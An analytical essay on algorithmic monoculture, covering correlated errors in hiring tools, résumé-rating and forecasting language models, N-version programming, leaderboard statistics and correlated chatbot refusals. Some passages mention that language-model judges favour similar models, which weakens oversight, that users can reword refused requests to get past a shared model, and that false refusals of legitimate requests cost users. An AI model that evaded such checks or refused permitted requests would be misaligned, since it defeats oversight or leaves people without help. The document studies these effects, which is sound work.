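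The researchers have made stronger and weaker claims about their results. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which the study's five researchers wrote for a general audience, states that the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply". Two days later, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published *Q&A*, an interview in which Sarah Bana, one of the five, told Smith (2026), "There is no causal evidence in our paper." The data support her more cautious claim. People who apply to one vendor's clients fail everywhere more often than they would if the employers' decisions were independent, but the data don't show how often the same people would have failed everywhere if the employers had used different vendors.

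The racial gaps in the same data appeared only at some positions. If every racial group had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group for each of those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed. Bana suspects that the games pick up behaviour that varies with race, which would affect all of the vendor's clients. She also points out that each model learns from the employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. Learning from current staff would produce a different bias at each employer, so it wouldn't necessarily reject the same people everywhere.

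### Would applying more widely help?

Job seekers learn the results only of applications they make, but pymetrics could run any applicant's stored game results through any of its models. Bommasani and colleagues asked it to do this for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and obtained usable results for 939 people and 495 models. None of the 939 failed every model, and the least successful passed 52, or about 11%.

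Nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they took the models that had assessed her and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew some of these models at random and measured the share of applicants who failed all of them. This share fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

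In the real application records, people chose how often to apply, and those who found a job usually stopped, so the people who made ten applications may have been unusually weak candidates. That could raise the observed rate above the baseline without any unusual agreement between models. The simulation avoided this problem by starting from a random sample of applicants and fixing the number of applications, and the gap was still there.

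The difference between 25 and 10 depends on a few unlucky people, though, since 0.1% of 939 is less than one person. The applicant who passed only 52 of the 495 models would have about a one in three chance of failing all ten models in a random draw, and about a 6% chance of failing all 25 in a larger one. An applicant who passed half of the models would almost never fail all ten. In practice, people near the bottom may need more than 25 applications, because several positions can use the same model.

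The vendor's models did not exclude anyone in the sample completely, which counts against the strictest version of Creel's worry. But people in the full dataset applied to an average of 1.24 pymetrics positions. An applicant who would pass one model in nine is unlikely to discover this in an ordinary job search, especially if the models she would pass are for jobs she doesn't want.

### Language models that read résumés

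Vendors are now building hiring tools on language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much such models agree. They asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. They then simulated markets in which up to 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

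If every firm used the same model, 75% of the applicants would get no interview, however many firms there were. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get none. When 20 firms used a random mix of the 20 language models, about 20% got none.

Restricting the firms to models from a single company left slightly more applicants without an interview than a random mix of all the models did. Giving each firm one of the companies' latest models also left slightly more without one. Both increases were small compared with the effect of putting every firm on the same model, partly because models from different companies already made similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings for 450 pairs of résumés and jobs, and found that the errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same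 company added only 0.02 to the correlation, which could be due to chance. Models that matched the human ratings better also tended to make more similar mistakes.

Many of the 20%, or 12 of the 60 applicants, may have been poor matches whom any sensible employer would have turned down. The résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), so about 40 of the 60 applicants for any given job had a résumé from another field, although IT and web development overlap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable because of such mismatches.

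They also tested Peng and Garg's predictions in a market where each of 30 firms could hire only one person. As predicted, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when every firm used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job when all firms used the same model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random. Firms made the best hires when each used a recent, accurate model from a different company, even though those models agreed with each other more than a random mix did. Accuracy can therefore matter more to firms than variety, but an applicant near the bottom of every ranking would still prefer variety.

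The models in this experiment date from 2024 and earlier. If more accurate models continue to make more similar mistakes, current models may agree even more, but confirming this would require repeating the test. The experiment measured ratings of applicants, so it doesn't show whether language models also refuse the same requests.

### When people only take a model's advice

A shared model can produce the same outcome everywhere only if its users follow its output. Recruiters with thousands of applications have little choice, but forecasters can ignore a model's predictions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that language models' errors had spread to users of Metaculus, a website where people predict future events.

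Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for their forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 between their errors removes only about 15% of the error variance, whereas it would remove two-thirds if the errors were independent.

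Some of this correlation probably comes from the way Spiro measures errors, as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. With this measure, a surprising event counts as a shared error for everyone who failed to expect it. If two people independently answer "about 50%" to every question, both will be wrong by about 0.5 in the same direction each time, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated.

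The second part of the study examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus users' combined forecasts moved towards the language models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the correct answers. After allowing for this, Spiro detected no effect from the models. This is very weak evidence that the models had no influence, because even if they had an effect of the size estimated, the study would have detected it only 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 such questions.

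The timing also makes an effect hard to find. Spiro used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and compared it with the output of later models. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. Recruiters or loan officers with less time and expertise might behave differently. Spiro suggests a randomized experiment in which some people forecast with a model's help and others without it. The same design would work for people who screen applications.

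A third test compared the topics on which humans and models were too optimistic. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT launched, with a correlation of 0.87, and became less similar afterwards. Spiro thinks the models learned existing human biases from their training data. The test covered only five topics, one of which had just six questions after the launch, so chance could easily explain the change.

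### The data that would settle the question

The most useful data would cover the same applicants at employers that share a vendor and at employers that don't. If people who fail at several pymetrics clients also tend to fail at companies that use other software or human screeners, the cause is probably something about the applicants, or biases that most screeners share. If they do much better elsewhere, the vendor is the more likely cause. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with the pymetrics records, because the records cover only pymetrics clients.

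Researchers could still use one vendor's records to study the narrower question of how much repeated rejection comes from reusing old game results. They could compare applications that reused a person's results with applications the same person made after replaying the games. If the outcomes agreed much less after replaying, reuse would account for much of the repeated rejection.

To find out how many rejections are mistakes, employers would have to consider some people whom the software rejects. Bana advises them to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage, see how they do, and repeat this regularly because jobs change. Researchers could then compare the job performance of people who fail everywhere with that of people who pass. Creel's argument would be much stronger if many of the people who fail everywhere turned out to be good employees.

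Public agencies don't currently collect data that could answer this question. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission receives yearly reports on the staff of companies with at least 100 employees, but these contain only totals, so they can't be used to link one person's applications. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' databases, or look for signs of systemic rejection in surveys of how long people spend looking for work. They cite the European Union's rules for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU as a model for researchers' access.

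The agreement with pymetrics barred the research team from sharing the data and required them to delete it all within 24 hours of the end of their access, due on 31 December 2025. Other researchers who want to repeat the analysis will therefore have to persuade pymetrics or another vendor to share its records.

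## How much agreement would there be without a shared model?

The usual baseline multiplies the decision-makers' failure rates together, which assumes that they fail independently and that every case is equally likely to fail. When some cases are harder than others, even decision-makers with nothing in common will fail together more often than this baseline predicts.

Suppose two separately built models face equal numbers of easy and hard cases. Each fails on 5% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, and their failures are independent within each group.

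| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Two separate models both fail | 0.25% | 20.25% | 10.25% |
| Two deployers of one model both fail | 5% | 45% | 25% |

Each model fails on 25% of all cases. Both fail on 10.25%, although they share nothing, because some cases are harder for both. If all cases were equally difficult, both would fail on only 25% × 25%, or 6.25%. Two deployers who use one model in the same way fail together on 25% of cases, but only 14.75 percentage points of that are due to sharing, since separate models would already fail together on 10.25%.

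The mistake gets much larger with more models. Ten separate models like these would all fail on about one case in 5,900, but multiplying their failure rates gives about one in a million, so the ratio H would be about 180 even without any monoculture.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the majority answer wins. If one of three programs makes a mistake, the other two should outvote it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that cost was a major obstacle. Language models have made programs cheap enough to write that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

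The method relies on the programs failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they may not, even if the teams never speak to each other. They treated the versions as a random sample of the programs that might have been written. For each input, some proportion of those possible programs would fail, and this proportion measures how difficult the input is. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is then

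(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In the example above, the average is 25% and the variance is 4%, so the probability that both versions fail is 6.25% + 4% = 10.25%. Two versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

Voting therefore helps less than engineers had hoped. In the example, a majority vote of three separate models would be wrong on 21.6% of cases, compared with 25% for a single model and the 15.6% we would calculate if we ignored that some cases are harder than others. On any case that more than half of possible versions get wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Eckhardt and Lee gave a condition under which several versions are better than one.

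A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions built by different methods and found that this variety makes joint failures less likely. The reduction can be large if different cases are hard for different methods. Suppose the second model in the example fails on 45% of the cases that are easy for the first and 5% of those that are hard for it. The two would then fail together on only 2.25% of cases, fewer than if their failures were independent.

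*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to the blog of Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The programmers had also mostly named the same parts of the problem as the most difficult.

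Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that some of these critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

Independence is much harder to confirm than to refute. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, independence predicts a joint failure on one input in ten billion, and few projects could run enough tests to check that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it as given. Accurate AI models present the same difficulty. Their joint failures are rare, so a small test that finds none is weak evidence that their errors are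 independent.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests can reveal correlated errors, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

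Some pairs agreed much more than that. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

The 60% average is weaker evidence of monoculture than it appears, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose that on every question one wrong option attracts three-quarters of all mistakes, and the other two attract an eighth each. Two completely separate models that are both wrong would then agree 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and some questions may be harder, and call for a measure that accounts for both. Tempting options can't easily explain the pair that agreed on 99.87%, though, since the other models answered the same questions.

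Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Their measure, CAPA, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as similar. Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they were as accurate as the real ones and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means that observed agreement equals chance agreement, and 1 is the maximum.

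Chance agreement here depends on the models' overall accuracy, not on which questions are hard. In the example with easy and hard cases, the two separate models are both right on 60.25% of cases and both wrong on 10.25%, so they agree on 70.5%. Two independent models with 75% accuracy would agree on 62.5%. If each case is a yes-or-no question and the models give definite answers, the score is (0.705 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625), or about 0.21, even though the models have nothing in common.

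Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain this trend and thought it unlikely, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But this check was about why similarity rises with accuracy, so we can't use it to tell how much of the similarity at any given level of accuracy comes from difficulty.

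Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A deployer that uses one model to check another also loses protection when both make the same mistakes, whether the cause is similar training or hard cases. The cause does matter, however, in deciding whether switching to a different model would help.

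### A baseline that allows for difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, repeated these measurements with a baseline that includes difficulty. Two of the three had helped to build the case they were re-examining, since Nikhil Garg is a co-author of the leaderboard study and Manish Raghavan of the two-firm hiring model. They borrowed the baseline from item response theory, which researchers developed to analyse exams. It gives the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

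Φ(*a*ᵢ × θⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A model with θ = 0 has a 95% chance of answering correctly when *d* = 1.64 and a 55% chance when *d* = 0.13, which are the easy and hard cases in the example.

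The baseline assumes that models answer independently once we know each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty and ability from the leaderboard results. They scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and calculated how far it was from its predicted probability. They then measured the correlation between these differences for each pair of models. In the example, the separate models have a correlation of 0.21 if we predict 75% for every case, and zero if we predict 95% for the easy cases and 55% for the hard ones.

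They applied four baselines to each leaderboard: Kim and colleagues' baseline, Goel and colleagues' baseline, an item response baseline with difficulty fixed at one value, and the full item response baseline. With the first three, most pairs of models were clearly correlated. With the full version, the correlations were much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the agreement in the earlier studies could therefore come from questions that are easy or hard for nearly all models.

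### How a uniform set of models hides its uniformity

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the same models' answers. If a leaderboard consisted of ten copies of one model, all ten would get each question right or all ten would get it wrong. The analyst would conclude that some questions were extremely easy and the rest nearly impossible, and those estimates would predict every answer almost perfectly. No unexplained agreement would remain, even though the models were identical.

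Jo and colleagues found something similar with real models. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed hardly correlated, even though they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among OpenAI's models became visible as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models to the data.

They ran a more controlled version with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and so tend to make similar mistakes. When analyzed alone, the forests looked uncorrelated, because the estimated difficulty of each case reflected its difficulty for random forests in particular. Their correlation appeared once the data also included 15 neural networks, two logistic regressions and 25 artificial models whose errors were independent by design.

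They also proved a result about how stable these estimates are. Many different sets of abilities and difficulties can predict nearly the same answers. If two sets differ by only a small amount ε in their predictions, the distance between the sets themselves is at most

(*C* ÷ √*h*) × ε

where *C* is a constant and *h* measures how varied the models and questions are. If *h* falls to a hundredth of its value, the possible distance grows tenfold. An analyst with very similar models therefore can't pin down which questions are truly hard, and can't say how much of the agreement difficulty explains.

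### How a richer baseline explains everything

A baseline can also allow for too much. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of agreement among any set of models, there is some baseline under which the models are independent. For example, suppose two copies of one model fail on the same 25% of questions. If the baseline treats those questions as a type that both copies are certain to fail, and the rest as a type that both are certain to pass, the copies count as independent, because no randomness remains once a question's type is known.

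A less extreme baseline can give each model several abilities, such as one for maths and another for reading. Jo and colleagues tried up to 64 abilities, and on both leaderboards the unexplained correlation shrank towards zero as the number grew. So an analyst's choice of baseline can determine whether they find monoculture nearly everywhere or nowhere.

They advise deciding, before looking at the results, which causes of agreement the baseline should allow for. Someone testing whether models behave alike because companies build them alike should allow for the difficulty of the questions but not for a shared architecture, since a shared architecture is part of what they are trying to detect. Analysts should also use a varied set of models and questions, and repeat the analysis with each baseline they consider reasonable. If the results differ, they should investigate why.

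Jo and colleagues followed this advice with their own data and reached different conclusions for the two leaderboards. They gave each model two abilities and looked at how the models spread out. The HELM models fell almost on a single line that followed overall accuracy. The data can't show whether this is because only ability and difficulty matter or because all the models are too similar to reveal what they have in common. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy or with strength in particular subjects, and more to do with the models' origins, such as their contributor and family. Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some monoculture on that leaderboard.

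They call measurements of monoculture "inherently subjective", which is fair when all we have is a table of right and wrong answers. It is less fair when applied to what deployers and their users most want to know, which is whether fewer people would fail everywhere if deployers used different models. The answer to that question doesn't depend on which baseline an analyst prefers, but finding it requires other data.

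### Applicants who do badly everywhere

The baseline in the 2026 hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues also does not account for difficulty, since some applicants would do badly almost anywhere. Jo and colleagues write about leaderboards and do not discuss the hiring study, so applying their lesson to it is an inference.

Applicants wouldn't have to be very unusual to produce the observed pattern. Suppose one applicant in eight is rejected at 90% of positions and the rest at 35%, with every decision made separately. The overall rejection rate is then 42%, about the same as in the study. Of the people who make four applications, 9.5% would be rejected every time, compared with 10% in the study. Of those who make ten, 4.4% would be, compared with 4%.

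I chose these numbers to fit, so they don't show that this is what happened. People who apply ten times may also differ from those who apply four times. The figures would be the same if the one in eight were good candidates whose ability the vendor's games consistently fail to measure. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so we can't tell from their data which is the case.

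The results of the experiment with invented applicants fitted the baseline, but its résumés were designed to be equally appealing. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this removes most of the variance in difficulty, and the simple baseline is correct when there is no variance. The experiment therefore suggests only that ordinary employers decide almost independently about similar applicants.

A baseline that allowed for differences between applicants wouldn't solve the problem if researchers estimated it only from the vendor's records. An applicant whom all of the vendor's models underrate would look weak, just as questions that are hard for random forests looked hard in general.

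### Comparing the same cases across models

Assessing the same applicants with and without a shared vendor would separate the effect of sharing from that of difficulty. Suppose two employers use one vendor's software, two use another's, and all four assess the same applicants, with each rejecting 25%. If difficulty is the only thing the employers have in common, every pair should jointly reject the same share of applicants, perhaps 10%. If two employers with the same vendor jointly reject 18%, and two with different vendors 10%, the extra eight percentage points come from sharing a vendor, since every pair judged the same people.

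The leaderboard data allow a rough version of this test, because all the models on a leaderboard answered the same questions. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, where they could also compare architectures, sharing one added about 8 points. These effects are small next to the excess over random choice, which was 27 points on HELM and 30 on Hugging Face. Most of that excess must come from something that models from different companies also share. It could be difficult questions, tempting wrong answers or similar training data, but this comparison can't distinguish among them.

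The same limitation applies to a comparison of hiring vendors. If both vendors had trained on similar data, they would reject some of the same good applicants, and in the test those rejections would be attributed to the applicants being difficult to assess. The test would then understate monoculture across the market. Only a measure of applicant quality from outside the models, such as later job performance, would reveal the understatement.

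Employers also choose their vendors, and those that choose the same one may want similar people. Researchers could control for this by running one set of applications through two vendors' software, or by having a random half of one vendor's clients switch to another. If people who had been rejected everywhere began to pass at the employers that switched, the original vendor would have been a large part of the cause of their rejections.

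The comparison should also work for refusals, although this is an inference. It may be easier, because researchers can send identical requests to many products without a vendor's records. The equivalent of a hard case is a request that almost any provider's model would decline, such as one for help making a weapon. Products on different models would agree in refusing it, so only the additional agreement between products on the same model would be evidence of a shared cause.

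## What changes when the shared decision is a refusal

The main defence of monoculture in hiring is that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share a model. This defence does not apply to refusals. When a language model declines a legitimate request, nobody else receives the answer in that person's place, so nothing offsets the loss.

### Nobody takes the refused person's place

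Refusals follow a threshold rule, so the result for one request doesn't depend on the others. If a woman suspects that her former husband has hidden a tracking device in her car and asks a chatbot where people usually hide them, the number of other people asking the same question doesn't affect whether she gets an answer.

Hedden and Raghavan accept in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that their counting argument fails under a fixed threshold. They set that case aside in hiring because it assumes that polyculture creates jobs. The matching assumption, that polyculture produces more answers, is reasonable for AI products. If ten products refuse different requests instead of the same ones, more people get an answer somewhere, and this uses only a little more computing time.

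The concession holds only if the shared model is about as strict as the models it replaces. Suppose two separate products each wrongly refuse 15% of legitimate requests. If their errors are independent, both refuse the same 2.25% of requests. A single shared model that wrongly refuses 1% would leave fewer people without an answer, so a good shared model can be better for users than two error-prone separate ones. The comparisons below hold each product's error rate fixed and change only how much the products share.

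Hedden and Raghavan don't discuss refusals, and they leave fields structured differently from hiring, such as medicine and criminal justice, to later work. Applying their concession to refusals therefore requires a small inference.

### The floor under false refusals

The earlier formula for requests that every product refuses also works for legitimate requests alone. If the shared layer refuses a share *s* of them, and each deployer's own rules independently refuse a share *q* of the rest, the share that all *k* deployers refuse is

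*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ᵏ

The chance that every deployer refuses never falls below *s*, however many a person tries. The table below is calculated from illustrative rates of *s* = 3% and *q* = 2%, not from measurements. The last column shows what would happen if each deployer still refused 4.94% of requests but decided independently.

| Products tried | Refused by all, with a shared layer | Refused by all, with separate decisions |
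|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 2 | 3.04% | 0.24% |
| 3 | 3.00% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 3.00% | about one in 12 trillion |

A second attempt helps with most refusals that come from a deployer's own rules, but later attempts add almost nothing. With the shared layer, a user refused once has a 62% chance of being refused by the next product, and a user refused twice has a 99% chance. If each product decided separately, the chance would be 4.94% each time. After two refusals, a user is therefore better off trying a product built on a different model.

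Deployers cannot lower the floor by reducing their own false refusals. If every deployer halved its own false refusals, the chance that a person who asks once is refused would fall from 4.94% to 3.97%, but 3% of requests would still fail everywhere. If the provider halved *s* instead, that chance would fall to 3.47%, and the share of requests that fail everywhere would fall to 1.5%.

The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to break a deployer's own rules, but deployers probably worry about similar topics. Suppose their rules affect only 4% of the requests that get past the shared layer, and each deployer refuses half of those. Each product would still refuse 4.94% of requests overall, but the share refused by both of two products would be 3.97% instead of 3.04%. With ten products, the share refused by all of them would be 3.00%, since even the affected requests would rarely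 be refused ten times.

A provider can also relax the shared layer for particular deployers. If it did so for a charity that helps stalking victims, *s* would be lower for anyone who found the charity's product, but everyone else would face the same floor as before.

### How much a false refusal costs

Correlation doesn't affect people who ask only once. In the example, their chance of a refusal is 4.94% whether or not the product shares its model with others. Sharing a model harms only people who would have tried elsewhere and succeeded.

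If one in five people who are refused tries a second product, 4.0% of people with legitimate requests end up without an answer when products decide separately, and 4.6% when they use the shared layer. If everyone who is refused tries a second product, the figures are 0.24% and 3.04%. Most applicants in the pymetrics records applied to only one position, but this is a poor guide to how many people would try a second chatbot, because asking one takes seconds and a job application can take hours.

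Other sources of help also limit the loss. The woman with the tracking device can search the web, ring a helpline or ask a mechanic to look under the car. The refusal may direct her to one of these. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that refusals range from brief unexplained denials to replies that give reasons or suggest alternatives. A refusal that names a good helpline might delay her by ten minutes.

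This protection weakens if the alternatives adopt the same model. If the search engine's summary and the helpline's chat service both run on the model that refused her, they are subject to the same minimum restrictions, though the mechanic would still be independent.

### A harmful request needs only one yes

A stalker could type the same question about tracking devices, and the argument for sharing decisions is much stronger for requests like his. Suppose each deployer wrongly grants 5% of harmful requests. If ten deployers decide independently, someone who tries them all has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of success. With twenty, the chance is 64%. If they all rely on one shared decision, his chance stays at 5% however many he tries. These figures again come from arithmetic, and they assume that he uses the same wording each time.

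A person determined to do harm is also more likely to keep trying. Someone with an idle or easily replaced question may give up after one refusal, but he has a reason to try every product on the market. Each new deployer can only improve his chances, because he needs just one to make a mistake.

The shared layer therefore sets a maximum rate of harmful answers, just as it sets a minimum rate of false refusals. If it stops a share *h* of harmful requests, and each deployer's own rules independently stop a share *m* of the rest, the share that at least one of *k* deployers grants is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *m*ᵏ), which never exceeds 1 − *h*. With *h* = 90% and *m* = 50%, one product grants 5% of harmful requests and at least one of ten products grants just under 10%, so the deployers' own rules halve the risk from someone who tries one product but barely reduce it from someone who tries all ten.

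*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem of several agents who can each take some action alone and who all want only what is best for everyone. If the action is harmful, it still happens as soon as one of them overestimates its value. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. In a historical example, the grazier Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

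In their model, each agent's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the value positive. With *N* agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

where *p* is the 16%. This reaches about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. No agent in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average. The trouble is that the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

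Agents who know about the curse can compensate by acting only when their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The group can also let one member decide for everyone. In their deliberately silly example, only the tallest person may act, and this does nearly as well as the best cut-offs. A provider's shared filter works similarly for its deployers. It also has the weakness that Bostrom and colleagues see in the height rule, because nothing protects the group from the decider's errors.

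The best argument for a shared filter is that separate filters must refuse more legitimate requests to stop a persistent user equally often. Suppose a filter scores every request, and the scores of harmful and legitimate requests are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and averages three points apart. A cut-off that lets through 5% of harmful requests stops 8.8% of legitimate ones. If a persistent user can try ten deployers whose filters err independently, each filter can let through only 0.51% of harmful requests to keep the user's overall chance of success at 5%. At that cut-off, each filter would stop 33% of legitimate requests, so people who ask once would be almost four times as likely to get a false refusal as under the shared filter.

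This argument depends on legitimate users giving up quickly. If the ten scores are independent, a legitimate user who tries two of the strict products is refused by both 11% of the time, which is worse than the shared filter's 8.8%. A user who tries three is refused by all three only 3.7% of the time. The same effect favoured polyculture in Peng and Garg's hiring market.

The gap between 40% and 5% also overstates the protection that sharing a model provides, because a user can reword a refused request and try the shared model again. A wording that works in one product will probably work in all of them.

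Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, and he would probably have kept them secret had he deferred to the others with access. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could have done some good by offsetting too much deference to authority. Among deployers, the dissenter is the one that answers a question all the others decline. It may be careless, or it may have noticed that most people who ask where trackers are hidden are afraid of being tracked.

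### Which error the deployers share

*Monoculture Robust Learning* uses the term "conjunctive error" for the event that all the models misjudge the same case. For legitimate requests, this is the event to avoid. For harmful ones, the event to avoid is that at least one model errs. If two deployers each err on a share *e* of cases, the two events are linked:

P(at least one errs) = 2*e* − P(both err)

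With *e* = 5%, two deployers that err independently will both err on 0.25% of cases, and at least one will err on 9.75%. If they share a decision, both figures are 5%. Correlation raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount. It therefore harms users when the shared error is a false refusal, and protects the public when the error is a harmful answer.

To weigh the two effects, we need to know how many requests of each kind there are and what each answer is worth. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared a "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead if either of two people approves it, with a "hierarchy", in which both must. Their algebra carries over to products. Let a fraction α of requests be legitimate, with a value of *x*₁ for each one answered, and let each harmful answer cost *x*₂. Each product grants legitimate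 requests with probability *p*₁ and harmful ones with probability *p*₂. A second separate product grants a request that the first refused with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and a second product that shares the decision never does. So separate decisions are better when

α × *x*₁ × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − α) × *x*₂ × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

Sah and Stiglitz found the same condition for polyarchy, which allows a second chance after a rejection, to beat hierarchy, which requires a second approval. The condition is the same because requiring a second approval loses exactly the cases that allowing a second chance gains.

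Suppose each product refuses 5% of legitimate requests and grants 5% of harmful ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The two error terms are then equal, and sharing is better only if a harmful answer does more than 999 times as much harm as a legitimate answer does good. That is surely true of help with a biological weapon, but not of most questions.

The break-even point falls quickly under more realistic assumptions. With ten products instead of two, separate decisions help legitimate users almost no further, since two attempts already succeed 99.75% of the time. But harmful requests succeed 40% of the time instead of 9.75%, so sharing is better once a harmful answer does 142 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. If only a tenth of legitimate users try elsewhere, while all harmful users try every product, the figure is 14. The rates are invented, but the results suggest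 that each kind of user's persistence matters about as much as the products' error rates. The harm and the good should both count only what the answer adds to the help the user could have got elsewhere.

Real products fall between complete sharing and complete separation. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 language models to approve or reject items on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They modelled each vote as depending on a hidden score and estimated the correlation between two models' scores separately for good and bad items. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. When they asked one model the same question again with some randomness, the correlation was usually close to 1, so repeating a question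 word for word rarely gives an independent second judgment.

It is an inference that refusals behave like these votes, but if they do, two products on models from different families that each wrongly refused 5% of legitimate requests would both refuse about the same 1.5%. The overlap would be 0.25% for independent products and 5% for identical ones. On harmful requests with the same error rate, at least one of the two would grant about 8.5%, compared with 9.75% if they were independent. Some of this correlation must come from items that are hard for every model. Ideally, products would agree about harmful requests and differ about legitimate ones, but Li and Hai's two averages are so close that different models don't seem to produce this pattern on their own.

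Sah and Stiglitz also describe an arrangement that reduces both errors, in which several separate units each require more than one approval. They say this corresponds loosely to a market economy. AI products work in roughly the same way, since a request has to pass several layers within one product, but a user who is refused can try another. Suppose each product applies two independent checks, and each check passes 95% of legitimate requests and 5% of harmful ones. Across ten wholly separate products, a harmful request has a 2.5% chance of succeeding somewhere, and a legitimate one almost never fails everywhere. If all ten share the first check, the harmful request's chance falls only to 2.0%, while 5% of legitimate requests fail everywhere.

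On these numbers, sharing adds very little safety once each product has a good check of its own. But adding that check raises the chance that someone who asks once is wrongly refused from 5% to 9.75%, and independent checks are hard to find.

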